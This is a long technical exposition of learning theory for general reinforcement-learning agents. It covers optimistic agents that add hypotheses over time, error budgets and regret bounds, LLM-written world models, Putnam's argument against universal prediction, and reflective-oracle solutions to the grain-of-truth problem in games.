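An agent can't count its own errors, because it would have to know the true environment. But it can check whether the members of its working set agree about the policy it is about to follow. Sunehag and Hutter call a step a point of ε-inconfidence if two members ν₁ and ν₂ assign this policy π values that differ by more than ε:

|V(π, ν₁, h) − V(π, ν₂, h)| > ε

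If the true environment μ is in the working set and the members agree to within ε, the agent can't be making an ε-error. Let ν be the most promising candidate, whose best policy is π. Then

V(π, μ, h) ≥ V(π, ν, h) − ε ≥ (best achievable value in μ after h) − ε

The first inequality holds because μ and ν are both in the set and the members agree to within ε. The second holds because the value under ν is at least as high as any policy could achieve in μ. The agent may act well at a point of inconfidence, so these points can greatly outnumber the errors.

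Let n(t) be the number of points of inconfidence up to step t. The designer chooses a budget function N(t) that grows without limit, such as √t, and puts all the environments in a list. After each step, the agent does the following:

1. Remove every candidate that the observations have ruled out.
2. If n(t) is less than N(t), add the next environment on the list.
3. Otherwise, add nothing.

The agent can admit another environment when the candidates rarely disagree, but if they often disagree, it resolves these disagreements first.

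### The theorem for deterministic environments

Sunehag and Hutter state their main theorem for γ = 0, when the agent cares only about the next reward, and for ε = 0, when any disagreement about that reward counts. The list contains the true environment, which enters the working set at some step C. The theorem then limits the number of errors up to step t:

errors up to t ≤ n(t) + C

The agent may make an error at every step before C. After that, it makes errors only at points of inconfidence, by the argument above.

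It remains to show that the true environment enters the working set. At a point of inconfidence, two candidates predict different rewards for the action that the agent takes. The actual reward contradicts at least one of them, and the agent removes it. The number of points of inconfidence therefore can't exceed the number of environments that have entered so far. If the agent stopped admitting environments, only finitely many would have entered, so n(t) would eventually stop growing. But N(t) grows without limit, so it would eventually exceed n(t), and the agent would admit another environment. Admissions therefore never stop, and every environment on the list, including the true one, enters after finitely many steps.

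This is not enough for weak asymptotic optimality, because the agent may admit too many environments while their predictions agree. Suppose that Left always gives 0.5 and Right always gives 0. The true environment is first on the list, and the k-th false candidate predicts that Right will give 1 at step 1,000,000 + k and 0 at every other step. For the first million steps, all the environments predict 0.5 for Left and 0 for Right, so the agent admits one per step. It then pulls Right for the next million steps, because at each step a different candidate predicts a reward of 1. By step two million, half of its actions have been errors, even if its budget was only √t. A list with increasingly long periods of agreement can cause this repeatedly.

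Sunehag and Hutter prevent this with a second condition, which delays the next admission if more than N(t) environments have already entered. Contradictions, and therefore points of inconfidence, then stay within the budget at every step. In the example, only about 1,000 false candidates would have entered by step one million. With γ = 0, an error costs at most 1, so the average gap up to step t is at most

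(C + N(t)) / t

This goes to zero if N(t)/t does, in which case the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. It can't be strongly optimal for all computable environments, because it is deterministic.

The earlier example of a lever that starts giving rewards late shows how adding environments to the set makes the agent explore. Left always gives a reward of 0.5. In environment νₖ, Right gives 0 before step k and 1 from then on. When Right started giving 1 at step 1,000, the Bayes-optimal agent never found out.

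Now suppose an optimist with γ = 0 starts with the single hypothesis that Right never gives a reward, and that its budget is √t. Environment νₖ enters at step k², and the agent checks it against the history before acting on it. An unrewarded pull of Right at step s rules out every νₖ with k ≤ s. The agent therefore pulls Right at steps 1, 4, 25 and 676, each time because a new environment predicts a reward, but gets none. The next new environment that fits the history is ν₆₇₇, which enters at step 458,329. Right has been giving rewards since step 1,000, so the agent gets one this time and pulls Right from then on.

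The agent lost half a unit per step for more than 457,000 steps, but this loss, averaged over its lifetime, tends to zero. It also did not need the true environment, ν₁₀₀₀, which would have entered only at step one million. The candidate it follows is false, but no observation will ever contradict it. In their 2013 paper on evolving hypothesis classes, Sunehag and Hutter similarly write that a wrong scientific theory may last a long time if it is useful and nothing contradicts it.

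A finite working set doesn't by itself make the agent computable. For the class of all computable deterministic environments, no program can produce the required list, because no program can check in general whether another program will always give a prediction. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's result that no computable deterministic agent is weakly optimal for that class. For a simpler class, such as deterministic environments with finitely many hidden states, a program can produce the list, and if γ = 0, a program can run the whole agent.

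### Fast and slow budgets

The designer can choose how slowly errors accumulate in the long run, but a slower rate means a longer wait before the true environment enters the set. The agent can't avoid this trade-off by adding no more environments once the true one is in the set, because it normally can't tell when that has happened.

Suppose the true environment is the 20th on the list and γ = 0. It enters the agent's finite set when the error budget N(t) reaches about 20. With N(t) = √t, this happens near step 400, but the budget grows to a million errors by step 10¹². With N(t) = log₂ t, it happens near step one million, and the budget at step 10¹² is about 40. The total bound includes the errors the agent may make before the true environment enters.

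| Budget N(t) | True environment enters near step | Error allowance at step 10¹² | Bound on all errors by step 10⁶ | Bound on all errors by step 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √t | 400 | 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 1,000,400 |
| Cube root of t | 8,000 | 10,000 | 8,100 | 18,000 |
| log₂ t | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,000,000 | 1,048,616 |

The logarithmic budget guarantees nothing for the first million steps, since the agent could be wrong at every one. Its total bound becomes lower than the square root's only after about 1.1 trillion steps. At step 10¹², the cube root's total bound is much lower than both, although the logarithm's eventually becomes lower still.

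The logarithmic budget does even worse if the true environment is further down the list. The 30th environment enters after 900 steps with the square root and after about a billion with the logarithm. In the example where Right starts to give reward at step 1,000, an agent with the logarithmic budget would try Right at steps 2, 8 and 512. The next useful new environment would enter at step 2⁵¹³, so in practice the agent would never discover the reward, even though it would be weakly asymptotically optimal.

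The wait can be much shorter if the list contains laws instead of complete environments. Each law predicts only some features of the environment. Sunehag and Hutter note that the theorem extends to an infinite list of laws. In the earlier example with 20 rooms, 40 laws generate more than a million environments. With a budget of √t, all 40 laws enter by about step 1,600. If the agent added complete environments one at a time under the same budget, the last would enter after more than a trillion steps.

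### Agents that care about later rewards

Sunehag and Hutter use γ = 0 to keep the argument simple and explain what changes when γ is larger. An agent that plans ahead can follow a bad plan for several steps before an observation contradicts it. Adding a hypothesis can also change the plan, even if no observation has contradicted it. For example, the agent may be walking to a room where one hypothesis predicts a reward. If a new hypothesis then predicts a larger reward in the opposite direction, the agent turns round and the steps it has taken are wasted.

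Errors can therefore occur shortly before an admission as well as shortly before a contradiction. Each environment that enters after the true one can add at most

2 · ln[ 1/(ε(1 − γ)) ] / (1 − γ)

ε-errors. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 92. With a budget of √t, the allowance at step 10¹² rises from one million to about 92 million, which is still a tiny share of the steps. For any fixed γ below 1 and any positive ε, the share of ε-errors still goes to zero.

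A larger γ can also delay when the true environment enters the set, which matters more if the budget grows slowly. A future disagreement counts as inconfidence at every step from which it affects the value by more than ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a single disagreement can count at 44 steps before an observation settles it. The first 19 candidates could therefore use up a budget of 19 × 44 = 836 before the 20th enters. The square root of t exceeds 836 after about 700,000 steps, but log₂ t does so only after 2⁸³⁶ steps. To avoid this, the designer could multiply the budget by 44 or count contradictions instead of points of inconfidence.

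### Why random environments are harder

Counting contradictions no longer works in a random environment, so Sunehag and Hutter rely on merging instead. Their stochastic theorem, again for γ = 0, uses any positive ε and never removes a candidate. It has two conditions:

- The true environment must be absolutely continuous with respect to every environment on the list. This means that any event with probability zero in a listed environment must also have probability zero in the true one.
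- After every history, some environment on the list must promise at least as much reward as the best action would really bring.

With probability 1, there is then a number C such that the agent makes at most n(t) + C ε-errors up to step t. Every environment on the list eventually enters the agent's finite set.

To prove this, Sunehag and Hutter first consider a fixed working set. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the forecasts of every member merge with the true probabilities under the agent's policy. Because the set is finite, its members eventually agree to within ε, and points of inconfidence stop occurring. The growing budget then exceeds n(t), and the agent admits another environment. Once the set contains a sufficiently promising member whose forecasts have merged with the truth, ε-errors can occur only at points of inconfidence. The proof assumes that, from some time on, the set always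 contains such a member. The second condition alone does not ensure this, because the list might provide a different promising environment for each history, and each might enter the set too late to help.

Absolute continuity is a very strong condition. Suppose the true environment is a fair coin and one candidate is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The long-run share of heads is exactly one half with probability 1 under the true environment, but with probability 0 under the candidate. The condition therefore fails for any list that contains both coins, and more generally for most lists of ordinary competing hypotheses.

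The condition does hold in the case Sunehag and Hutter have in mind, where every environment on the list is a mixture that gives the true environment positive weight. But each hypothesis the agent adds is then a prior that already covers the whole infinite class. The theorem therefore doesn't show how to act well in a random environment by adding one simple hypothesis at a time, and the agent loses the saving in computation that made a small working set attractive.

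Even with this condition, the theorem gives no bound on the average error rate. In the deterministic case with γ = 0, a newcomer adds at most one contradiction, but in a random environment its forecasts may take any finite time to merge with the others, and the agent can't know in advance how long. For example, after a million steps of which only 100 were inconfident, a newcomer might cause ten million inconfident steps in a row, raising their share from 0.01% to 91%. The budget rule prevents further admissions during this time but doesn't shorten it. The next newcomer could cause the same problem after another long period of agreement.

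The theorem implies that the error rate is close to zero infinitely often, provided that N(t)/t goes to zero. Each time the agent admits an environment, n(t) is below N(t), so the total number of errors is at most N(t) + C. But weak optimality also requires the error rate to stay close to zero between these times.

### Limiting the cost of each newcomer

Sunehag and Hutter propose to fix this by removing stochastic candidates after enough evidence against them. They point to the adaptive k-meteorologists algorithm, published by Carlos Diuk and colleagues in 2009, which excludes one of two candidates when they have disagreed substantially m times. The choice of m depends on how confident the designer wants to be that the excluded candidate is false. In a deterministic environment, m = 1 gives complete confidence. With a similar rule, each newcomer could cause only a limited amount of inconfidence.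 To bring the average gap to zero, the agent would also have to reduce ε as it admits more environments. Sunehag and Hutter left this for future work.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) proves a limit of this kind for a finite class. Its version of BayesExp compares each surviving candidate's forecast with the Bayesian mixture's under the best policy for each candidate and for the mixture. If a forecast differs enough from the mixture's under one of these policies, the agent spends a fixed number of steps following the policy that gives the largest difference. It then adds each candidate's squared difference to that candidate's running total and drops any candidate whose total becomes too large. When no difference is large enough, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy.

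For K candidates and a probability of failure δ, the number of ε-errors is at most of the order of

K / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln[ 1/(ε(1 − γ)) ] · ln(K/δ)

With 10 candidates, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound, including constants, is about 27 billion, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁵ for MERL. Each candidate can cause at most about 1.5 million exploration phases of 67 steps. The bound is large, but the agent can calculate it in advance, unlike the time two forecasts take to merge.

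The number of steps spent testing each candidate has to rise slowly as the class grows. In the hardest class that Lattimore and Hutter construct, one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with a probability slightly above one half until some step and slightly below it afterwards. This change comes at the end of a different phase in each candidate, so the agent has to test the lever again in every phase. It also has to be right every time, which takes on the order of ln(K/δ)/ε² pulls per phase. An agent that keeps admitting candidates may face a similar series of tests, each needing slightly more evidence than the last.

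Part of this argument works for an infinite list. The probability that BayesExp discards the true environment depends on that environment's prior weight, not on how many other candidates there are. But a finite loss for each candidate still adds up to an infinite total, so the agent would have to admit candidates slowly enough for the average loss to go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter note that no uniform error bound is possible for countable classes in general, but they expect BayesExp can be extended to them with problem-dependent bounds.

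A fixed prior over the whole class can also limit the total. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* explains why exploration becomes rare in the version of BayesExp for infinite classes. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can expect to gain only a finite amount of information about which environment it is in. The weights 2^(−i), for example, have an entropy of 2 bits. This limit covers all the candidates together. The optimistic agent with a growing set has no comparable limit, because it treats every new candidate the same way however late it is added.

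*Competing with an infinite set of models in reinforcement learning*, by Phuong Nguyen, Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, Daniil Ryabko and Ronald Ortner (2013), gives an algorithm that adds models one at a time in random environments, with a bound on its total loss, or regret. Each model is a rule that summarises the history as one of several states. The agent assumes that, for at least one rule on an infinite list, the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Leike and colleagues report that the regret after T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the regret per step goes to zero. The result requires that the agent can always get back to the states that matter, and it applies to undiscounted reward, whereas Sunehag and Hutter's agent discounts later rewards.

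For general stochastic environments, the later guarantees are for agents that use the whole hypothesis class at once, such as Thompson sampling and Cohen and colleagues' Inq. Sunehag and Hutter's question about an optimistic agent that adds stochastic hypotheses one at a time still appears to be open.

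## In what order, and how fast, should new models be added?

An agent with a growing set of models may have no prior weights, but the order in which it adds models has much the same effect as a prior. In a fixed infinite class, a forecaster's total error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment, so a small weight allows many errors. In a growing set, the agent can be wrong at every step until the true environment is added, so adding it late also allows many errors. Infinitely many candidates cannot all come early in the order, just as they cannot all have the same prior weight.

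In *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005), the learner has an infinite list of experts, follows one of them at each step and sees only that expert's loss. Experts with smaller prior weights enter later, because otherwise the learner's loss estimates could become arbitrarily large. To keep the estimates right on average, the learner divides each loss it observes while exploring by the probability of having tested that expert. If it explores on 10% of steps and then picks a particular expert with probability one in a million, a single loss of 1 counts as 10 million.

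Until an expert enters, the learner assigns it the highest loss that could be estimated for any active expert. This penalizes new experts much more than GrowingHedge does, which assigns them the learner's own past losses. But only finitely many experts are active at once, so a computer can run the learner even if the list contains every program. Poland and Hutter prove that the learner eventually does roughly as well as any computable strategy, with an average gap that shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/10). Ignoring constants, this bound takes ten billion steps to reach 0.1. They report that a different argument improves the rate to almost t^(−1/3), which would take about 1,000 steps.

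### Models that compress history into states

In *Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Maillard and colleagues (2013) calculate how much worse an agent performs in a random environment when a suitable model comes late in its list. Their models are the rules mentioned earlier, which summarise the history as a state. One rule might keep only the last two observations, and another might extract the position of the pieces from a video of a board game. A rule whose states leave out nothing relevant is called a Markov model. The list must contain at least one Markov model, but the agent doesn't know which rule that is.

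The algorithm, IBLB (Infinite Best Lower Bound), works in episodes. Episode k lasts 2^k steps and considers the first k² models on the list, so episode 10 lasts 1,024 steps and considers 100 models. Each episode has two phases:

1. **Exploration.** Every model gets the same number of steps. During a model's turn, the agent treats it as Markov, estimates where each action leads, and follows the best policy for the most favourable estimates that fit the data.
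2. **Exploitation.** The agent gives each model a score, which is its average reward so far in the episode minus a penalty for uncertainty. It then follows the policy of the model with the highest score. The penalty is larger for models with many states or little data.

If a model's average reward falls below its score during exploitation, the agent drops the model for the rest of the current run and moves to the next best. The run ends when the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state has doubled. Every model is then available again, so a good model dropped through bad luck can be used again.

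The agent never checks whether a model is Markov. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) explains that such checks may be very difficult or even impossible. With high probability, a Markov model always passes the reward test. Any model that the agent prefers to it must have a higher score and keep yielding at least that much reward. A false model does no harm if the agent earns enough reward with it, just like a false candidate that the optimistic agent never has reason to abandon.

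Suppose the j-th model is Markov. With high probability, the agent's regret after T steps, compared with the best policy for that model, is at most of the order of

D·S·√A·(log T)^(4/3)·T^(2/3) + 2^√j

where S is the model's number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. The last term, 2^√j, is the cost of waiting for the model to enter.

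The 100th model enters in episode 10, after 1,022 steps, and the 400th enters in episode 20, after 1,048,574 steps. Moving a model from place 100 to place 400 therefore roughly squares its entry cost. If √j is not a whole number, the model has to wait for the next episode up, so the 101st enters after 2,046 steps. (The published formula rounds √j down, but the derivation requires rounding up.)

One can translate this schedule into a prior by giving each of the 2k − 1 models added in episode k the weight w = 2^(−k)/3, which makes the weights sum to 1. The agent can then lose about 1/(3w) steps of reward while waiting for a model to enter. The 400th model has a weight of about one in three million, so the agent can lose up to a million steps of reward, while a forecaster with the same prior would have a total error of at most 15. Reward and forecasting error are different quantities, but the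 loss from waiting grows in proportion to 1/w, while the forecaster's bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The forecaster tests its whole class with every observation, whereas a model that has not entered can't influence the agent.

The constants in the theorem are large. For a Markov model with five states, two actions and D = 10, the bound falls below T, and so becomes informative, only after more than 10¹⁸ steps. The actual regret may be much lower, but the exploration phases are also long. With the published settings, there is no exploitation before episode 24, which starts after about 17 million steps. Exploration still takes up 29% of episode 30, but only 3% of episode 40.

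For a finite set of N models, Maillard and colleagues reduce the regret to the order of √(N·T), ignoring logarithmic factors and the models' sizes. Their algorithm chooses the model with the highest estimated reward, after a penalty for complexity, instead of giving every model equal time. At T = 10¹², √T is one million, compared with 100 million for T^(2/3). Nguyen and colleagues left achieving this rate for an infinite list to future work.

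### The price of adding models faster

Under the IBLB schedule, the set contains about (log₂ T)² models after T steps. Models far down the list therefore enter very late, with the 10,000th entering after about 10³⁰ steps. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the set could instead grow like T^b, for some b between 0 and 2/3. The j-th model would then enter after about j^(1/b) steps, but the regret would rise to the order of T^(2/3 + b/2), because the agent has to spend time exploring every model it adds.

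| Models in the set after T steps | 100th model enters after | 400th model enters after | 10,000th model enters after | Order of the regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (log₂ T)² | 1,022 steps | 1 million steps | 10³⁰ steps | T^(2/3) |
| T^(1/3) | 1 million steps | 64 million steps | 10¹² steps | T^(5/6) |
| T^(1/2) | 10,000 steps | 160,000 steps | 100 million steps | T^(11/12) |

At T = 10¹², ignoring constants, these regrets are 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1 per step. The proof's calculation seems to allow a somewhat better exponent, 2/3 + b/3, if the exploration phases lengthen as the set grows, but the trade-off remains.

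The logarithmic schedule is better than T^(1/3) for a designer who expects a good model among the first few hundred, because T^(1/3) adds those models later and has higher regret. A polynomial schedule makes sense if the designer has little idea where the good models are. Choosing a schedule is like choosing a budget function for Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, except that IBLB adds models at fixed times, whether or not the current ones agree.

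### Drawing models at random

Nguyen and colleagues also consider an agent that draws its new models at random. Suppose each draw has at least a 1% chance of producing a Markov model. The agent needs 299 draws to be 95% sure of getting one, and it will have made them by episode 18, which starts after about 262,000 steps. (Their lemma, which is looser, guarantees this only by episode 34, after 17 billion steps.)

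In another version, the agent draws models at random, without repeats, and favours simple ones. If a model has an L-bit description and has not yet been drawn, the next draw produces it with probability at least 2^(−L). The table compares this with a list ordered from the shortest description to the longest. No description is the beginning of another, so at most 2^L models have descriptions of L bits or fewer.

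| Length of description | Draws needed for 95% certainty | Model enters by step, if drawn at random | Model enters by step, if listed by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 95 | 1,022 | 62 |
| 7 bits | 382 | 1 million | 4,094 |
| 10 bits | 3,067 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3 billion |

Random drawing has the weaker guarantee in every row. The sampling procedure also has to go through a list of the models and their description lengths, and it assumes that the designer knows the sum of 2^(−L) over the whole list. A designer with that information could usually sort the list instead. Random drawing is more useful when a process produces models but there is no list of what it might produce, as in science.

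### How likely is a theory to be suggested?

In their paper on evolving hypothesis classes, Sunehag and Hutter propose an ideal for such a process. The probability that someone suggests a theory τ should be

P(τ suggested) = P(τ considered, given earlier suggestions) × P(τ true, given the data)

They set the probability of considering τ to 2^(−K), where K is now the length of the shortest program that produces τ given the earlier suggestions as input. A small variation on a known theory therefore counts as simple, even if the theory itself is complicated.

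For example, suppose a theory takes 20 bits to describe from scratch but 4 bits as a variation on an earlier one. Its chance of being considered rises from about one in a million to one in 16. If the data make it only 0.1% likely to be true, its chance of being suggested is one in 16,000. A less familiar theory that takes 12 bits and is 50% likely to be true has a one in 8,192 chance, so it is about twice as likely to be suggested.

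Multiplying the two probabilities assumes they are independent, which is doubtful because people often think of a theory because the data point to it. Simplicity may also count twice, since Sunehag and Hutter favour priors that give simple theories more weight, and such a prior already affects the probability that τ is true. They add that a practical process should favour theories that are convenient to work with, and suggest this as one reason tree structures are so common in science.

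### Unconceived alternatives

Sunehag and Hutter use this proposal to answer a challenge from the philosopher Kyle Stanford. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford discussed the danger that scientists believe a theory only because they can't conceive of the alternatives. Sunehag and Hutter concede that science is irrational by the strict Bayesian standard, which requires a positive prior for every alternative. They argue that it can still be rational in a weaker sense if it meets three conditions:

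- A hypothesis's chance of appearing depends on how probable it is, given the evidence and a prior over all possible hypotheses.
- Once it has appeared, scientists judge it by how well it fits the evidence.
- Scientists choose experiments that will eventually falsify wrong hypotheses.

If these conditions hold, new evidence for a theory that nobody has thought of makes somebody more likely to think of it, so evidence that is old by the time the theory enters the set has already counted.

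Sunehag and Hutter assume the first condition but give no way to compute the distribution it describes. The probability that a theory is true depends on a prior over all possible theories, and a small working set was supposed to make that calculation unnecessary. No program can compute K in general either. Sunehag and Hutter call the distribution implicit, meaning that only the process that generates hypotheses represents it, and they accept that a real process will at best approximate it. But Stanford questions whether scientists' ways of generating theories are good enough. Scientists can test the theories that someone has suggested, but they have no similar test for how probable the missing ones are.

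A weaker assumption would be that every theory always has at least some fixed chance of being suggested. Each theory would then appear eventually, but possibly very late. In the table above, a theory with a description of only 10 bits can take 7 × 10¹⁶ steps to appear. The third condition is also stronger than what Sunehag and Hutter's own optimistic agent achieves, since that agent can keep a false hypothesis forever if following it loses no reward. Their argument shows what a process for generating theories would have to be like for science to be rational in the weaker sense, but it gives little reason to think that the actual process is like that.

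### Programs written by a language model

Several recent agents use a language model to generate their hypotheses. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had GPT-4 write Python programs that predict the result of each action in a deterministic environment. A program has to reproduce all the recorded data and imply that the agent can reach a reward. The second requirement is a form of optimism. GPT-4 revises programs that fail, and each revision joins a growing set. The system uses Thompson sampling to decide which program to revise next, favouring those that explain more of the data. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the agent built a working model from its first 50 actions, whereas standard deep reinforcement learning took over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. However, GPT-4's training data almost certainly covered the rules of Sokoban, so the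 right program was unusually easy to generate. In a set of small grid worlds with rarer rewards, an agent starting from scratch solved the harder tasks only if its programs had to meet the optimism requirement.

In *Memento 3*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar agent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. Claude Opus 5 writes its hypotheses in a rulebook, translates the rulebook into a program, and revises both when a prediction fails. The agent uses a program only if it reproduces every recorded frame exactly. It completed all 25 public games in 7,518 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline.

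Many programs can pass this test. If every wall so far has been in column 7, "boxes stop at walls" and "boxes stop at column 7" both give the data a probability of 1, so the data can't change the ratio between their probabilities. The agent prefers shorter rulebooks and programs, which corresponds roughly to prior weights of 2^(−length), but which programs are suggested and which count as simpler depend on the language model. Its training takes the place of the distribution that Sunehag and Hutter assumed. The results suggest that this works well for games that people designed, but they don't show how long the right program would take to appear in a less familiar kind of environment.

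Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping two models at once, so that a single wrong one would be less likely to determine everything the agent sees. On the game with the highest human action count, the agent took 597 actions with two models and 899 with one. They compared only one run of each version, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Checking hypotheses against past data seems to matter as much as the supply of hypotheses. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this check from a similar agent, and the agent's score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9% to 62.3%. In one game, a revision made without the check improved the program's predictions for the current level but reduced its agreement with the whole history from 97.7% to 65.2%.

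## What if the true environment is in no class the agent can hold?

Most of the guarantees so far require the true environment to be in the agent's class at the start or to enter it later. One exception is Ryabko's countable mixtures, which can predict some processes to which they give no weight. But no computer program can learn every computable sequence, however it chooses or enlarges its class. The true environment is especially likely to be missing from the class when it contains other agents, because their behaviour may depend on what they expect this agent to do.

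### A computable sequence that defeats a given program

In 1963, Hilary Putnam argued that Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal formal method of induction could not succeed. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof. Let p be any program that reads the zeros and ones so far and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. Now build a sequence as follows:

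1. Run p on the sequence so far.
2. Add a symbol to which p gives a probability of at most one half, choosing 0 if there is a tie.
3. Go back to step 1.

These steps are a program, so the sequence is computable. But p never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so its forecasts never converge on the sequence. Under logarithmic loss, p loses at least ln 2 at each step, which adds up to at least 693 over 1,000 steps. If p is a mixture, the sequence can't be in its class, because a mixture that gives the sequence a positive weight w never loses more than ln(1/w) in total.

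Suppose the agent is the one from the raven example, which starts with a uniform prior over the bias of a coin. It gives 0 and 1 equal probability at first, so the sequence starts with 0. The agent then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so the next symbol is 1. This restores the tie, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The pattern is simple, but the agent never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half.

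The agent could add the alternating sequence to its class, but the enlarged agent would be another program, and the same steps would produce another sequence that defeats it. A growing working set has the same problem if a program supplies the new hypotheses, because the agent and that program together form a single program.

The universal mixture learns every computable sequence, but no program can compute it. For Solomonoff's version, a program can at least approximate the probability of any finite sequence from below. To make a forecast, however, the agent has to divide one of these probabilities by another, and Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate all the results from below. If one could, another program could write ones until the approximation showed that the forecast for another 1 was above one half, write a 0 instead, and repeat this forever. It would always reach the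 next 0, because the mixture learns any sequence that is all ones from some point on. The result would be a computable sequence on which the mixture's forecasts never converge. This contradicts the fact that the mixture learns every computable sequence, so no such approximation exists.

The mixture's forecasts are only limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to them, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Anyone who needs a forecast must therefore decide when to stop refining the guess. If a program makes that decision, the whole forecaster is a program and Putnam's argument applies to it. The argument also works at higher levels of computability, so no limit-computable predictor can learn every limit-computable sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that a universal prediction method is impossible.

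Putnam's argument doesn't show that nature would ever produce such a sequence, which has to be designed to defeat one particular program. But an opponent in a game may have good reason to do the opposite of what the agent expects.

### Opponents who are also learning

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each assumes that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each player's best reply is then to choose a definite side based on how often the other has shown heads. Neither is tossing a coin, so each player's strategy is outside the class the other considers.

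Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, show what happens if the players avoid this. Each player knows its own payoffs and chooses the best strategy given its beliefs about the others. If those beliefs are compatible with the others' actual strategies, the players eventually predict one another accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. A grain of truth is enough to make the beliefs compatible.

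It is hard to find a class of strategies in which this condition holds for every player. The class has to contain each player's best reply to its beliefs about the class, and adding these replies changes what the players have to believe. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Strategy gₜ cooperates until step t, or until another player defects, and then defects forever. A player who is nearly sure of facing g₁₀ may do best by playing g₉, which defects one step earlier. This best reply is also in the class, but the class is designed for this one game.

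John Nachbar proved that larger classes face an obstacle. In many repeated games, no class can have all four of these properties:

- The players learn to predict one another.
- The class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
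- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

### A class that contains its own best replies

One way around this is to give up the third property. This requires a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that Kim and Lee use for AIQI. Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced it in 2015. The agent can ask the oracle whether a program will produce a certain output with probability above some fraction q. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below q, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. Programs can query the oracle while they run, so a program can query it about itself.

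A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random in this case, so there is no contradiction.

Some programs may never produce an output. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so every program defines a complete strategy. A list of all programs that can use the oracle is therefore a list of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues show that this class of strategies contains one that acts as a mixture over the whole class, as well as the best replies to that mixture.

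An ordinary program could estimate the values of two actions as precisely as it liked but might never find out whether they were exactly equal. With an oracle, the agent can use an auxiliary program that outputs "a" with probability

½ · [ 1 + V(a) − V(b) ]

where V(a) and V(b) are the values of the actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, this probability is 0.55. The agent asks whether it is above one half, gets the answer yes, and takes action a. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent's choice is then random too.

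This explains how the agent can face an opponent that does the opposite of what the agent expects. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent asks the oracle which side the agent considers more likely, then shows the other. The agent's forecasts have to merge with the opponent's true probabilities, which can happen only if the agent eventually gives each side a probability of exactly one half. The oracle may then answer at random, which makes the opponent unpredictable.

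Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein first used reflective oracles to address the grain-of-truth problem in 2016. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, that paper did not correctly state or prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, in which the players are Bayes-optimal. Their own paper states and proves one. Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles, for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations.

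| Work | Agents | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein | Thompson sampling | Any computable game, which the players need not know | The probability that each player is within ε of its best reply approaches 1 |
| Wyeth and colleagues | Bayes-optimal | A known repeated game with unknown opponents | Play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, with probability 1 |
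| Meulemans and colleagues | Bayesian agents that also predict themselves | Several agents, each with a grain of truth | Each agent's policy is eventually within ε of the best one under its own beliefs |

The first two results hold for limit-computable strategies, because at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Players in the unknown games need Thompson sampling because a Bayes-optimal player might never explore enough to learn the game. The class that Meulemans and colleagues construct includes all computable universes, where a universe is an environment together with the agent. By Putnam's argument, no program can compute the forecasts of an agent that learns all these universes.

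An agent may act differently when it also predicts its own behavior. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. If the agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability 0.9, it expects 0.54 from cooperating and 0.28 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treated the copy's choice as independent of its own would defect. Meulemans and colleagues therefore replace the Nash equilibrium with the subjective embedded equilibrium, which allows agents to believe that their choices are correlated.

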